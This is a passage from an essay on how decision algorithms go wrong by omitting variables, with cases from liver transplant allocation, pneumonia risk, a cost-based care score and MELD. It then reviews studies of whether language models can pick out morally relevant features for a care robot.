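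Both predictions stop at five years. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain that about 85% of patients live at least five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a new liver is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. The score therefore depends mainly on how long a patient would live without a transplant. Younger patients tend to live longer without one, which lowers their scores, even though they usually have the most years to gain.

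Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.5 years without a transplant and a 65-year-old 1.5 years. The table shows what each would gain from the liver, in years, depending on how far ahead the score looks. (Apart from the 4.5, the numbers are invented.)

| Period counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.0 | 4.5 − 1.5 = 3.0 | 65-year-old |
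| Ten years | 8.7 − 2.5 = 6.2 | 7.5 − 1.5 = 6.0 | 30-year-old |
| Whole life | 30 − 2.5 = 27.5 | 12 − 1.5 = 10.5 | 30-year-old |

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis who had discovered the score by accident. When she asked the National Health Service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She used an online calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had built with his team to work out how the score affected younger people. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. According to Narayanan and colleagues, research published in 2024 confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

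A patient group predicted this in 2015, three years before the scheme began, when it objected through official channels that a five-year limit would underestimate what younger people gain. It also pointed out that the proposal gave no weight to the effect of a long wait on a young person's career and family.

The designers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods. Survival 20 years from now also depends on treatments nobody has invented yet, which is a reasonable argument for treating long-range predictions with caution but a weak one for ignoring those years altogether. A score that stops at five years values every later year at zero, which is a worse estimate than ordinary life-expectancy tables would give. The lack of data is also less of an excuse than it was. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a joint statement by patient charities,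 says that longer-term data now exist and asks the scheme's managers to consider using them.

The stronger defence is that the scheme saved lives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, report that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. Later figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. In the years after it began, some of which Covid-19 disrupted, the share was between 6% and 12%. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old one, but suspect this is because it measures urgency better or because livers are now shared nationally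 instead of regionally. Neither change would need a five-year limit. Fewer deaths overall also don't show that the score treats young patients fairly.

Doctors can partly soften the effect of the score. They turn livers down often enough that one patient received 34 offers. Each transplant centre also chooses who gets the livers of donors whose hearts have stopped, which supplied about a quarter of the transplants in the scheme's first 90 months. Doctors can use these livers to help patients who do badly under the score, so PSC Support's *NLOS* calls them a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease typically diagnosed in patients' twenties or thirties. But Meredith found that no doctor could override the score and that she could not appeal against it.

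In 2025 a review committee recommended changes, four of which PSC Support describes in its response to the draft: a score based on need, no use of age as an unadjusted variable, a tool for calculating scores, and a way for patients to appeal. That December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the next phase, so the new scheme was still to come at the start of 2026.

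A score based on need would rank equally ill patients equally, regardless of how many years each stood to gain. That would remove the reversal in the table, but it would also give up the aim of saving the most years of life. The review also calls for the measure of need to include quality of life, which a prediction of survival leaves out. Patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis have described their time on the list as "just existing". PSC Support agrees with the committee that there is not yet a validated way to measure quality of life for liver patients, which is a fair explanation for the gap but does not make it less important.

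### The same score and patients with cancer

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) reported a different fault in the score. In the scheme's first three years, excluding the months when it was suspended because of Covid-19, patients with liver cancer rarely received a liver through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

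Attia and colleagues then ran the score on simulated patients with chronic liver disease, giving them cancer and changing nothing else. The patients' chances of an offer went down, because the score predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant. The letter's measure of this effect was typically 2.08 for a small cancer, 1.49 for a large one and 2.07 for several.

Narayanan and colleagues trace the result to the score's design, which used one set of models for patients with cancer and another for patients without it, each built from its own group's data. The people in the cancer data may have been younger or healthier in ways the models didn't account for. If so, the effect of those differences appeared in the score as an effect of cancer. This would not have been obvious from the weights, because the fault appears only when someone scores the same patient with both sets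 of models.

*The Lancet* also printed replies. According to a reader's comment beneath the article by Narayanan and colleagues, one reply, from Raj and colleagues, argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. It also stressed that the new score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. This argument may justify giving fewer livers to cancer patients as a group, but it doesn't explain why having cancer, with everything else the same, should raise a patient's predicted survival without treatment.

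NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, five months before the letter appeared. Narayanan and colleagues say that this corrected the bias against cancer patients. The update did not fix the five-year limit. In May 2023, after discussion in its monitoring committee, the organisation also set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though that factor had been statistically significant.

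### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s a research project in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the models learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces a real pattern in the data to how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma. Hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model's data recorded who had asthma and who died, but not who had received intensive care. If hospitals had used the model to decide whom to admit, they would have sent asthma patients home because earlier asthma patients had survived with hospital treatment.

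The formula for omitted-variable bias shows how the sign can change. Suppose asthma raises the risk of death by 4 percentage points, intensive care lowers it by 10, and asthma makes a patient 60 percentage points more likely to get intensive care. A model without the treatment then gives asthma a weight of 4 − (0.6 × 10) = −2. (These numbers are invented.)

The project's most accurate model was a neural network. Given a patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they could not check whether it had learned other dangerous patterns that the rule-based program had missed.

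This worry was sensible. Caruana and colleagues later used data from 14,199 pneumonia patients to train a model whose effects can be graphed separately for each variable and for some pairs of variables. It predicted deaths about as well as models that people can't interpret. It showed the asthma pattern again, and it also showed a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain, perhaps because they get help sooner. A doctor who sees a graph like this can redraw it or set the effect to zero.

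Adding a variable for intensive care would have been better in principle, because the model could then have estimated the risk for asthma patients who did not receive it. But that estimate requires some records of such patients. If hospitals had sent every asthma patient to intensive care, the data could not have separated the effect of the disease from the effect of the treatment, and someone who knew about asthma would have had to estimate the risk instead.

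The researchers found the fault before any hospital relied on the model, so it harmed no one. Narayanan and colleagues call the case a textbook example of why it helps to use models that people can read.

### Cost as a proxy for illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated health problems extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so they use a commercial score to help choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

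The score used insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. It did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, the Black share of the group above that threshold would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

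The predictions of cost were accurate for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep people from getting the care they need, such as poverty, distance and a lack of trust in doctors. People who can't get to a clinic cost less to insure, and the score used low cost as a sign of good health.

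A proxy like this is a form of omission, because a score that ranks patients by the cost of the care they get has no variable for the care they need but don't get. Two patients who each need $10,000 of care should rank equally, but if one misses $3,000 of that care, that patient ranks lower. The proxy would do little harm if the amount of missed care were small or about the same for everyone. Here it was larger for Black patients, so they lost places to white patients who were less ill.

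A hospital that wants to help the sickest patients should not assume that they will cost the most, though there are reasons to use cost. Sicker people do cost more on average, insurers already have the figures, and one purpose of these programmes is to avoid expensive emergencies. Health also has no single measure that a company could have used instead.

Doctors helped decide which patients to enrol, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the bias. Changing what the score predicted reduced the bias much more. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a score that predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction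 of 84%.

That trial does not show what every hospital uses today. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. It requires hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. The bias here came from the quantity that the score predicted, so checking inputs is sensible but only a start.

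### Creatinine and sex in the MELD score

The United States ranks most adults who need a liver transplant by MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, which estimates how likely a patient is to die within three months without one. When MELD was first used for this ranking in 2002, it had three variables, all from blood tests: bilirubin, clotting time and creatinine. Sodium was added in 2016. Earlier rankings had relied partly on time spent waiting and on signs of illness that doctors judged for themselves. Using only blood tests made sense because they are harder to dispute or exaggerate.

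Creatinine is a waste product from muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Women have less muscle on average, so a woman can have the same creatinine level as a man but worse kidney function. MELD included creatinine but not muscle mass, so it underestimated how sick many women were.

A standard American formula for kidney function gives almost the same result for a man with 1.8 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre and a woman of the same age with 1.4. The original MELD score multiplies the natural logarithm of creatinine by 9.57, so the man gets 9.57 × ln(1.8/1.4) ≈ 2.4 more points than the woman for similar kidney function. That difference can change their order on a list that puts the sickest patients first.

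*Disparities in Liver Transplantation Before and After Introduction of the MELD Score* (Moylan, Brady and colleagues, 2008) compared outcomes among patients on the transplant waiting list. After MELD was introduced, 23.7% of women and 21.4% of men died or became too sick for a transplant within three years, while 39.9% of women and 48.7% of men received one. Women were somewhat less likely to get a liver before MELD too, so the score can't account for the whole difference. Many donor livers are too large for a smaller person, and MELD has no variable for height.

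*MELD 3.0* (Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues, 2021) proposed a corrected score that gives women an extra 1.33 points, adds albumin (a blood protein) and lowers the maximum creatinine level that counts. Among patients who had died on the waiting list, the new score moved a net 8.8% into a higher priority group than the previous score, which would have given them a better chance of a transplant. In a simulation of the whole system, deaths on the list fell only slightly, from 7,850 to 7,788, though the ranking improved most for women. American transplant centres began using the new score in July 2023.

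MELD 3.0 only partly fixes the problem. With normal albumin, it gives the man in the example 2.8 more points than the woman for his creatinine, and the 1.33 points it adds for her sex reduce the difference to about 1.5. Sex is also a proxy for muscle and whatever else puts women at greater risk. A very muscular woman still gets the 1.33 points, while a frail man who has lost most of his muscle gets none. A direct test of kidney function would treat both of them more accurately, but hospitals would have to carry it out reliably on everyone waiting for a liver, whereas they already have each patient's sex on record.

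### How people found the faults

| System | What it used | What it left out | Who lost | What exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK liver score: age | Survival over five years | Every later year | Younger patients | A patient group's objection; later, a patient's complaint |
| UK liver score: cancer | Separate models for patients with and without cancer | Other differences between the two groups | Patients with liver cancer | Waiting-list records and simulated patients |
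| Pneumonia model | Illnesses, test results and deaths | Intensive care | Nobody, since no hospital used it | Reading the rules |
| US care score | Future cost | Care that people needed but did not get | Black patients | Health records compared by race |
| MELD | Creatinine | Muscle | Women | Deaths and transplants compared by sex |

The faults need different repairs. Intensive care was an ordinary missing variable, and recording it would have helped. The British score measured the right quantity, survival, but over too short a period, so its designers need to extend the period or stop claiming to measure life-years. More detail would not have helped the model that predicted cost, because even a perfect prediction of spending would still have ranked patients by spending. The manufacturer had to predict something else. These faults overlap, since five-year survival is also a proxy for lifetime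 survival.

Anyone could have found the five-year limit by inspection, without seeing the weights. The 2015 patient group needed only a description of what the score measured. To catch the asthma rule, somebody also had to read what the model had learned and know enough medicine to distrust it. To find the cancer fault, people had to run the model on pairs of patients who differed in one respect, like the contrast pairs that test a moral variable. Meredith did something similar with the online calculator.

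Cost and creatinine are harder to classify. A careful reader could have suspected a problem with both from the start, since doctors know that creatinine depends on muscle, and it is well known that some Americans have trouble getting medical care. But to learn whether the effect was large enough to matter, researchers had to compare the scores with what happened to patients, separately for each group. Obermeyer and colleagues could do so only because they had the score's inputs and predictions along with the patients' health records, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product.

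Predictive models are usually tested by whether their predictions come true, but a designer who checked only that would have had no reason to correct faults like these. Asthma patients did die less often, Black patients did cost less, and young people with liver disease are more likely to survive five years without a transplant.

Checking the list of variables for sensitive characteristics works no better. The care score left out race and still disadvantaged Black patients. The British score included age, but its time limit made it disadvantage younger patients. MELD became fairer to women when its designers added sex. Leaving out race, as Freedman and colleagues did in their kidney survey, does not protect against a proxy that already reflects the effects of unequal treatment.

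Complaints can reveal what all these checks miss, provided somebody has to answer them. In the United States, a transplant centre can ask a national board for an exception when a MELD score doesn't reflect how urgently a patient needs a liver. The centre can appeal if the board refuses, as UNOS's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* explains. The board's files could also help the people who maintain the score. If the board keeps granting exceptions for the same reason, that reason is a strong candidate for a new variable.

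## Using language models to pick out what matters

A doctor who asks a transplant board for an exception can describe the patient in ordinary prose and include facts for which MELD has no variable. GenEth and the liver scores can't use that description because they accept only variables that somebody listed beforehand. A language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can read it. The designer therefore no longer has to list the variables before a case arises.

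Suppose Mrs. C's robot writes these notes and passes them to a language model:

> The radio is on. There is a thud in the bathroom at 19:42. C. gets up after four minutes, says she is fine, and asks the robot not to tell anyone. The towel rail is hanging off the wall. The evening pill box contains apixaban and atorvastatin. C. asks twice what day it is.

A language model could pick out blood thinners, a blow to the head and the capacity to decide as relevant, even though the notes don't mention them. Apixaban is a blood thinner, she may have hit her head on the towel rail as she fell, and someone who asks twice what day it is may be confused. The model's designers would not need to have anticipated details such as the towel rail.

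With a fixed list, d reduces every situation to the same variables, and f turns them into a verdict. With a language model, the robot first turns the situation s into a text, t(s), and the model then turns the text into a list that can differ from case to case. The test of sufficiency applies to the text, because no language model can tell apart two situations that produce the same text. Somebody therefore still has to decide what the robot writes down. The language model may also overlook facts in the text.

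The harm from missing a relevant variable depends on how the language model is used. A design team that asks it for candidate variables loses little if it misses one, because the team has other sources and can reject bad suggestions. But a robot that relies on the model on the evening of the fall may fail to call an ambulance because of a similar omission. The second use therefore requires good evidence of moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant variables from an unfiltered description.

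### An early extractor and the feature problem

Joseph Kwon, Josh Tenenbaum and Sydney Levine made an early attempt to automate the search with a language model, which they called an automatic feature extractor. According to Kierans and colleagues, the researchers prompted the model to extract the salient information from several variations of one scenario. Like contrast pairs, variations help because the differences between them are easy to spot.

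Kierans and colleagues say this method works in controlled settings but does not carry over to new situations. A robot sees Mrs. C's fall only once, so it has no variations to compare. Kierans and colleagues call the lack of a general method the feature problem.

Tests have the same problem, because a benchmark can check only for the features its designers anticipated. A model that finds a relevant fact they missed may get no credit. A model may also get credit for mentioning a consideration that plays no part in its conclusion. Kierans and colleagues found no benchmark that combined a shared vocabulary for moral norms, an evaluation of the reasoning and a test of whether models identify what is morally salient.

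They suggest writing out moral theories in a standard form, because many theories specify which facts matter. This would help with part of the problem. A program using a theory like Ross's would know to look for promises, but it would still have to recognise that "I told her daughter we'd ring" is one.

### Vignettes that give the answer away

Researchers usually test language models on vignettes, short written cases that somebody has already tidied up. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call these cases pre-highlighted and identify five things that their writers do:

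- keep only details that obviously matter
- use loaded words such as "steal" or "lie"
- present the case as a dilemma, usually with a forced choice at the end
- cut eye-catching but irrelevant details, such as the weather
- rely on the reader's assumption that a writer mentions only what matters

A version of the robot's notes with the relevant facts already picked out might read, "A frail woman on blood thinners hits her head and begs her robot to deceive her daughter. Should it?" Anyone could list the relevant variables from that, because the writer has done the hard work of selecting them.

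Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much this matters. The first used 12 published vignettes. Six language models and a group of lay people listed the morally relevant features of each case, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then chose the better answer in each pair they were shown, for each task, without being told that language models had written some of the answers. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and four of the six did better at identifying the relevant features.

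For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o, one of the six models, rewrite them to remove morally loaded language and add irrelevant details. A moral philosopher picked the best 12. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features, according to a new group of 586 assessors.

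The results come from the Bradley-Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues also used for their kidney survey. Each coefficient β is the log-odds that assessors prefer a language model's answer to the lay answer, so the language model's expected win rate is 1 / (1 + e^−β). For β = −0.35, this is 1 / (1 + 1.42), or about 41%. The table shows the significant results for identifying features as win rates, and a dash means no significant difference from lay people.

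| Model | Published vignettes: β | Win rate | New vignettes: β | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 58% | – | – |
| o1 | 0.24 | 56% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | 54% | −0.14 | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 53% | −0.35 | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | – | −0.21 | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |

These differences are modest, since even the worst-performing model would still win about two comparisons in five. The drop is nevertheless consistent with the idea that pre-highlighted vignettes make language models look better than they are. In the second experiment, no model did significantly worse than lay people at giving reasons or drawing conclusions, so the models were weak mainly at picking out the features and weighting them.

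The irrelevant details may not have caused the whole drop. The new stories also lacked loaded words and could not have been in the models' training data, which may have included the published vignettes. The lay answers were new too, and so were the assessors, most of whom lived in Britain, whereas most of the first group lived in North America.

Several lay people answered each vignette, and Kilov and colleagues compared the models with only the best response. This is a harder test than a comparison with an average lay answer, and three of the models still did about as well on the new stories.

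The second experiment also included 12 professional philosophers, and the researchers again used the best answer for each vignette. The philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the five tasks. Kilov and colleagues take this to suggest that lay people reason about such cases about as well as philosophers do. It may instead be that the lay assessors could not recognise a better answer. An assessor who has overlooked a relevant fact may think that a philosopher who lists it is making too much of a detail.

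If that happened, the models' scores partly measure what lay people like to read. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the assessors, that all 12 cases were dilemmas between individuals, and that a poor answer on the first task could affect the later ones. Style alone is unlikely to explain the drop, though, because assessors in the first experiment had preferred the features picked out by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek to those picked out by lay people.

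The question about further information is especially relevant to a designer, because an omitted variable may not appear in the text. Four models beat lay people on this task with the published vignettes, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash did so with the new ones. Gemini was also one of the three that did worse at finding what mattered in the text, so doing well on one task doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. Few other studies test whether models can identify missing information, though researchers have built ClarifyDelphi, a system that asks clarifying questions.

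### Irrelevant stories before the question

Some psychologists report that people are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. They collected 60 distractors (30 short stories and 30 images), divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One pleasant story describes a quiet breakfast with a newspaper. An unpleasant one describes a drunk man who grabs "you" by the sleeve at a railway station. They excluded extreme events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty.

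They put the stories in front of questions from three existing benchmarks. The first, MoralChoice, uses Gert's ten moral rules to label pairs of actions, and 687 of its cases have a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of driving on. For these cases, the table gives each model's average probability, in per cent, of picking the action that follows the rule.

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
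|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

Shaw and colleagues emphasise that distractors can shift judgments by more than 30%. That figure comes from Llama, the smallest of the four models. A neutral story lowered Llama's score by about 20 points and an unpleasant one lowered it by another 9, so most of the drop came from putting any unrelated text before the question. Qwen fits the theory better, because only the unpleasant stories lowered its score.

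GPT-4.1 lost only about one point after an unpleasant story, though the change was statistically significant. In the cases without a clearly better option, no kind of story significantly changed its answers from those it gave without a story. Stories also made no significant difference to its answers on 250 long posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

But the stories did affect GPT-4.1's answers. On 500 short questions about whether an action is wrong, its average probability of answering "It's wrong" rose from 29.0% without a story to 32.2% after a pleasant story, 32.8% after an unpleasant one and 35.5% after a neutral one. All three increases were significant. The neutral stories had the largest effect, so the pattern doesn't resemble the effect of a bad mood on a person.

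The images had much weaker effects than the stories. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help and made some of them worse. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one case, Qwen's reasoning mentioned an unpleasant story about an untidy roommate and suggested that "the user" might be in a bad mood.

That reasoning suggests that a model that has learned to predict text may be working out what an irritated person would do, not what anyone should do. The stories are about "you", and the MoralChoice question then asks which action "you" would take. Shaw and colleagues similarly suggest that stories of people behaving well under bad conditions may be rare in the training data. A designer could reduce this problem by asking which option is right and keeping the robot's notes in the third person. Shaw and colleagues also suggest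 cutting the text down to the core facts before asking for a decision. That could help, but whoever cuts the text has to choose the variables first.

Shaw and colleagues admit that whether a fact is morally irrelevant is subjective and depends on context. They also didn't vary the number, position or intensity of the distractors. A more important limitation for choosing variables is that the experiment recorded only verdicts. A model might identify exactly the right facts but weigh them differently after reading about a drunk man, and the fault would then be in f, not in the list of variables.

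### A thousand cases and a similarity score

The most optimistic result comes from some of the researchers who reported the drop in 2025. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) introduces MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 short cases. The researchers wanted a test that needs no human assessors, partly because AI may now write many online survey answers. They also didn't want one language model to grade another, because the grader would need the ability being tested.

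Their solution is to check whether a model gives the same answer with and without noise. If a change to the text makes no moral difference, a morally sensitive model should list the same features before and after it. The test has five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 writes the cases, which cover 50 combinations of themes from moral foundations theory in four social settings, from family life to relations with outsiders.
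2. The researchers make five noisy versions of each case. Three begin with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story from Shaw's collection, one has irrelevant details in the text, and one follows an unrelated chat.
3. Each model lists the morally relevant features of each version three times, and the researchers merge the three lists.
4. Another program turns each feature into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two such lists measures their similarity, with 1 for the same direction.
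5. For each feature in one version, the researchers take the similarity of its closest match in the other version, then average these scores. They do this in both directions.

The two directions reveal different mistakes. A low match from the clean list to the noisy one means that a feature has disappeared, while a low match in the other direction means that a new feature has appeared.

Kilov and colleagues tested eight models released between February and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. They estimated a bad score for each model by comparing its answers to unrelated cases. These floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, and every model scored at least 0.16 above its own. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much smaller and older model, scored at or below the average floor of 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect answers that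 are unrelated to the case.

The average match score is much worse at detecting the loss of a single variable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model lists six variables from a clean account of Mrs. C's fall. In the noisy version, five of them reappear in nearly the same words and match at 0.95. The sixth, that she takes blood thinners, should have made the robot call an ambulance, but it is missing, and its closest match is her age, at 0.60. The average is (5 × 0.95 + 0.60) / 6 = 0.89, which is higher than any of the eight models scored.

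On the same assumptions, the average would be 0.85 if two variables out of seven were missing. It would fall to 0.61, the average floor, only if about 97% of them were missing. An average of 0.85 could also mean that the model listed every variable in slightly different words, so the average doesn't show whether a change is harmless or dangerous. Reporting the lowest match in each case as well would help, since it is 0.60 in the example with two missing variables. A stricter test would put one decisive fact in each case and count how often the model lists it.

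Exceeding the floor also doesn't show how much the noise changed the answers. To measure that, one would compare two separate sets of answers to the same clean case. If they also matched at 0.85, the noise probably changed very little, but if they matched at 0.95, it changed a good deal.

The number of features did differ significantly from the clean version in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content into more or fewer items, but acknowledge that their measure might instead be too coarse to detect real moral changes.

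They also say that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. A model that gave the same vague list for every case would get a perfect stability score, and so would one that missed the blood thinners both with and without noise. They rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that the answers without noise are good, and they recommend checking some answers on the new cases too. Their other caveats are that they used only one program to measure similarity, that the cases are in English and follow a Western classification of morality, and that doing well on written cases doesn't guarantee good conduct in practice.

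### Why the results differ

| | Kilov and colleagues, 2025 | Shaw and colleagues | Kilov and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six from 2024 and early 2025 | Three small ones and GPT-4.1 | Eight from early 2026, set to reason at length |
| Morally loaded wording | Removed in the second experiment | Kept | Kept |
| What the models produced | Features, weights, reasons and conclusions | Verdicts | Lists of features |
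| What counted as success | Lay assessors preferred the answer | Noise did not change the verdict | The list stayed similar |

Better models probably explain part of the difference. MORPH-1K reuses Shaw's stories, so milder distractors don't explain it. Shaw also found that reasoning made a model's verdicts more stable. But the two measures differ too much to show how much of the difference is due to better models. A model could keep the same list of features after an unpleasant story, as in MORPH-1K, and still change its verdict, as in Shaw's experiment.

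The wording of the cases may matter just as much. Kilov and colleagues selected 1,000 cases, favouring those that scored highest on a dictionary of moral vocabulary. In their sample case, Anika Patel wants a paid agency to replace her family's yearly ritual for sharing out the care of elderly relatives. The text explicitly describes the ritual as pressuring the same women into unpaid work, and it ends with the question of whether respecting family structures is an obligation. The noisy version adds a ticking clock and creaking chairs but keeps all of the original wording, including the words that signal what matters morally. The 2025 experiment also removed the loaded words, which makes its cases closer to a robot's notes.

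The noisy version also mentions that Anika is a nurse, a detail meant to be irrelevant. Two experts checked 30 of the altered cases and agreed almost completely that the additions made no moral difference. But because she is a nurse, Anika may be better placed than her father to judge whether a paid agency can look after their relatives, and the family may expect more of her. If so, a model that added her job to its list would lose points for picking out a morally relevant fact. Deciding which details are irrelevant enough to add as noise therefore takes the same moral judgment as choosing variables.

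Both scoring methods have weaknesses. In the 2025 experiment, an answer could earn credit for finding something new only if a lay assessor recognised it. The experiment also recruited its assessors through Prolific, one of the survey platforms that the later paper describes as vulnerable to AI-written answers. MORPH-1K avoids human assessors but cannot credit a model for finding anything. The obvious next experiment would be to give the newer models the 12 rewritten stories from 2025 and have assessors check their answers against a list of decisive facts agreed beforehand.

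### Moral content or cue words

Even a correct list leaves open how the model produced it. In 2026 Haas and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating the moral competence of language models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, summarise the three difficulties that it raises:

- **The facsimile problem:** a good answer may reproduce patterns from the training data instead of reasoning about the case.
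- **Moral multidimensionality:** a good judgment depends on many considerations that interact, and some facts in a case are not morally relevant at all.
- **Pluralism:** one model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints.

The facsimile problem matters most when a case is unusual. A model trained on thousands of stories about elderly people who fall will probably mention head injuries, but its training data may include very few stories in which a robot's charging cable caused the fall. Pluralism is a danger when the model runs on the robot, because two similar falls could get different lists of what matters if their descriptions suggest different moral theories. It can be useful to a design team, which can ask for one list from Ross's standpoint and another from a utilitarian's, then combine them.

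One way to investigate the facsimile problem is to look inside a model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) does this with 14 openly available models and 227 contrast pairs, each made up of two short phrases that differ by a few words. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differ in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and some describe only good or bad things, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought. Five people who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs. Each model then completed a sentence such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", or the same sentence without "morally".

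The researchers first examined attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied one head's output from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse one and measured how much the answer changed. The ten heads they had previously picked in each model as seeming most specific to moral answers accounted for about the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The heads therefore seem to help with evaluation in general. They also affected the answer when nobody's conduct was at issue, as when someone wins or loses a raffle.

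Liga and colleagues then looked at features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity that a second program has learned to pick out. Features that earlier tests had linked to morality mostly responded to the word "morally". They were active when the sentence about the harvest ended in "is morally", but nearly inactive when a sentence about mocking a child ended in "is".

When asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, the models gave the highest probability to the annotators' answer for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then removed or altered the internal direction associated with moral words in eight models. In seven of them, the preference for the better version of a moral pair weakened by 2% to 11%. So these models can tell moral matters from matters of manners, but the distinction has only a small effect on their judgments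 of what is good or bad.

The ten heads also mattered when the prompt didn't ask for a judgment, and for 400 ordinary sentences from another benchmark. Removing them reduced the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. The models were therefore evaluating conduct even without a cue such as "morally", which is encouraging for a robot whose notes never use moral words.

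But in each of these short phrases, the words that matter make up much of the text. The experiment doesn't test whether a model would find "apixaban" in a page of notes. The 14 models are also fairly small, so the eight models in MORPH-1K may work differently.

Most of the internal features that the researchers linked to morality in these models would be poor signals for monitoring a robot's language model and alerting a nurse when a "moral" feature becomes active. They would probably activate on a weather report that contained the word "morally" and barely activate while the model processed an account of Mrs. C's fall.

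## Deciding when the list is good enough and what to do if it is not

A language model can easily keep suggesting new variables for Mrs. C's robot, but using them takes a lot of resources. No test can prove a list complete, so the designers have to decide when to stop adding variables and what the robot should do in a case that the list doesn't cover.

### What an extra variable costs

Each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible descriptions, from 512 with nine variables to more than a million with 20. With 20, the model would have to extrapolate from a few hundred human judgments to cases that nobody has considered.

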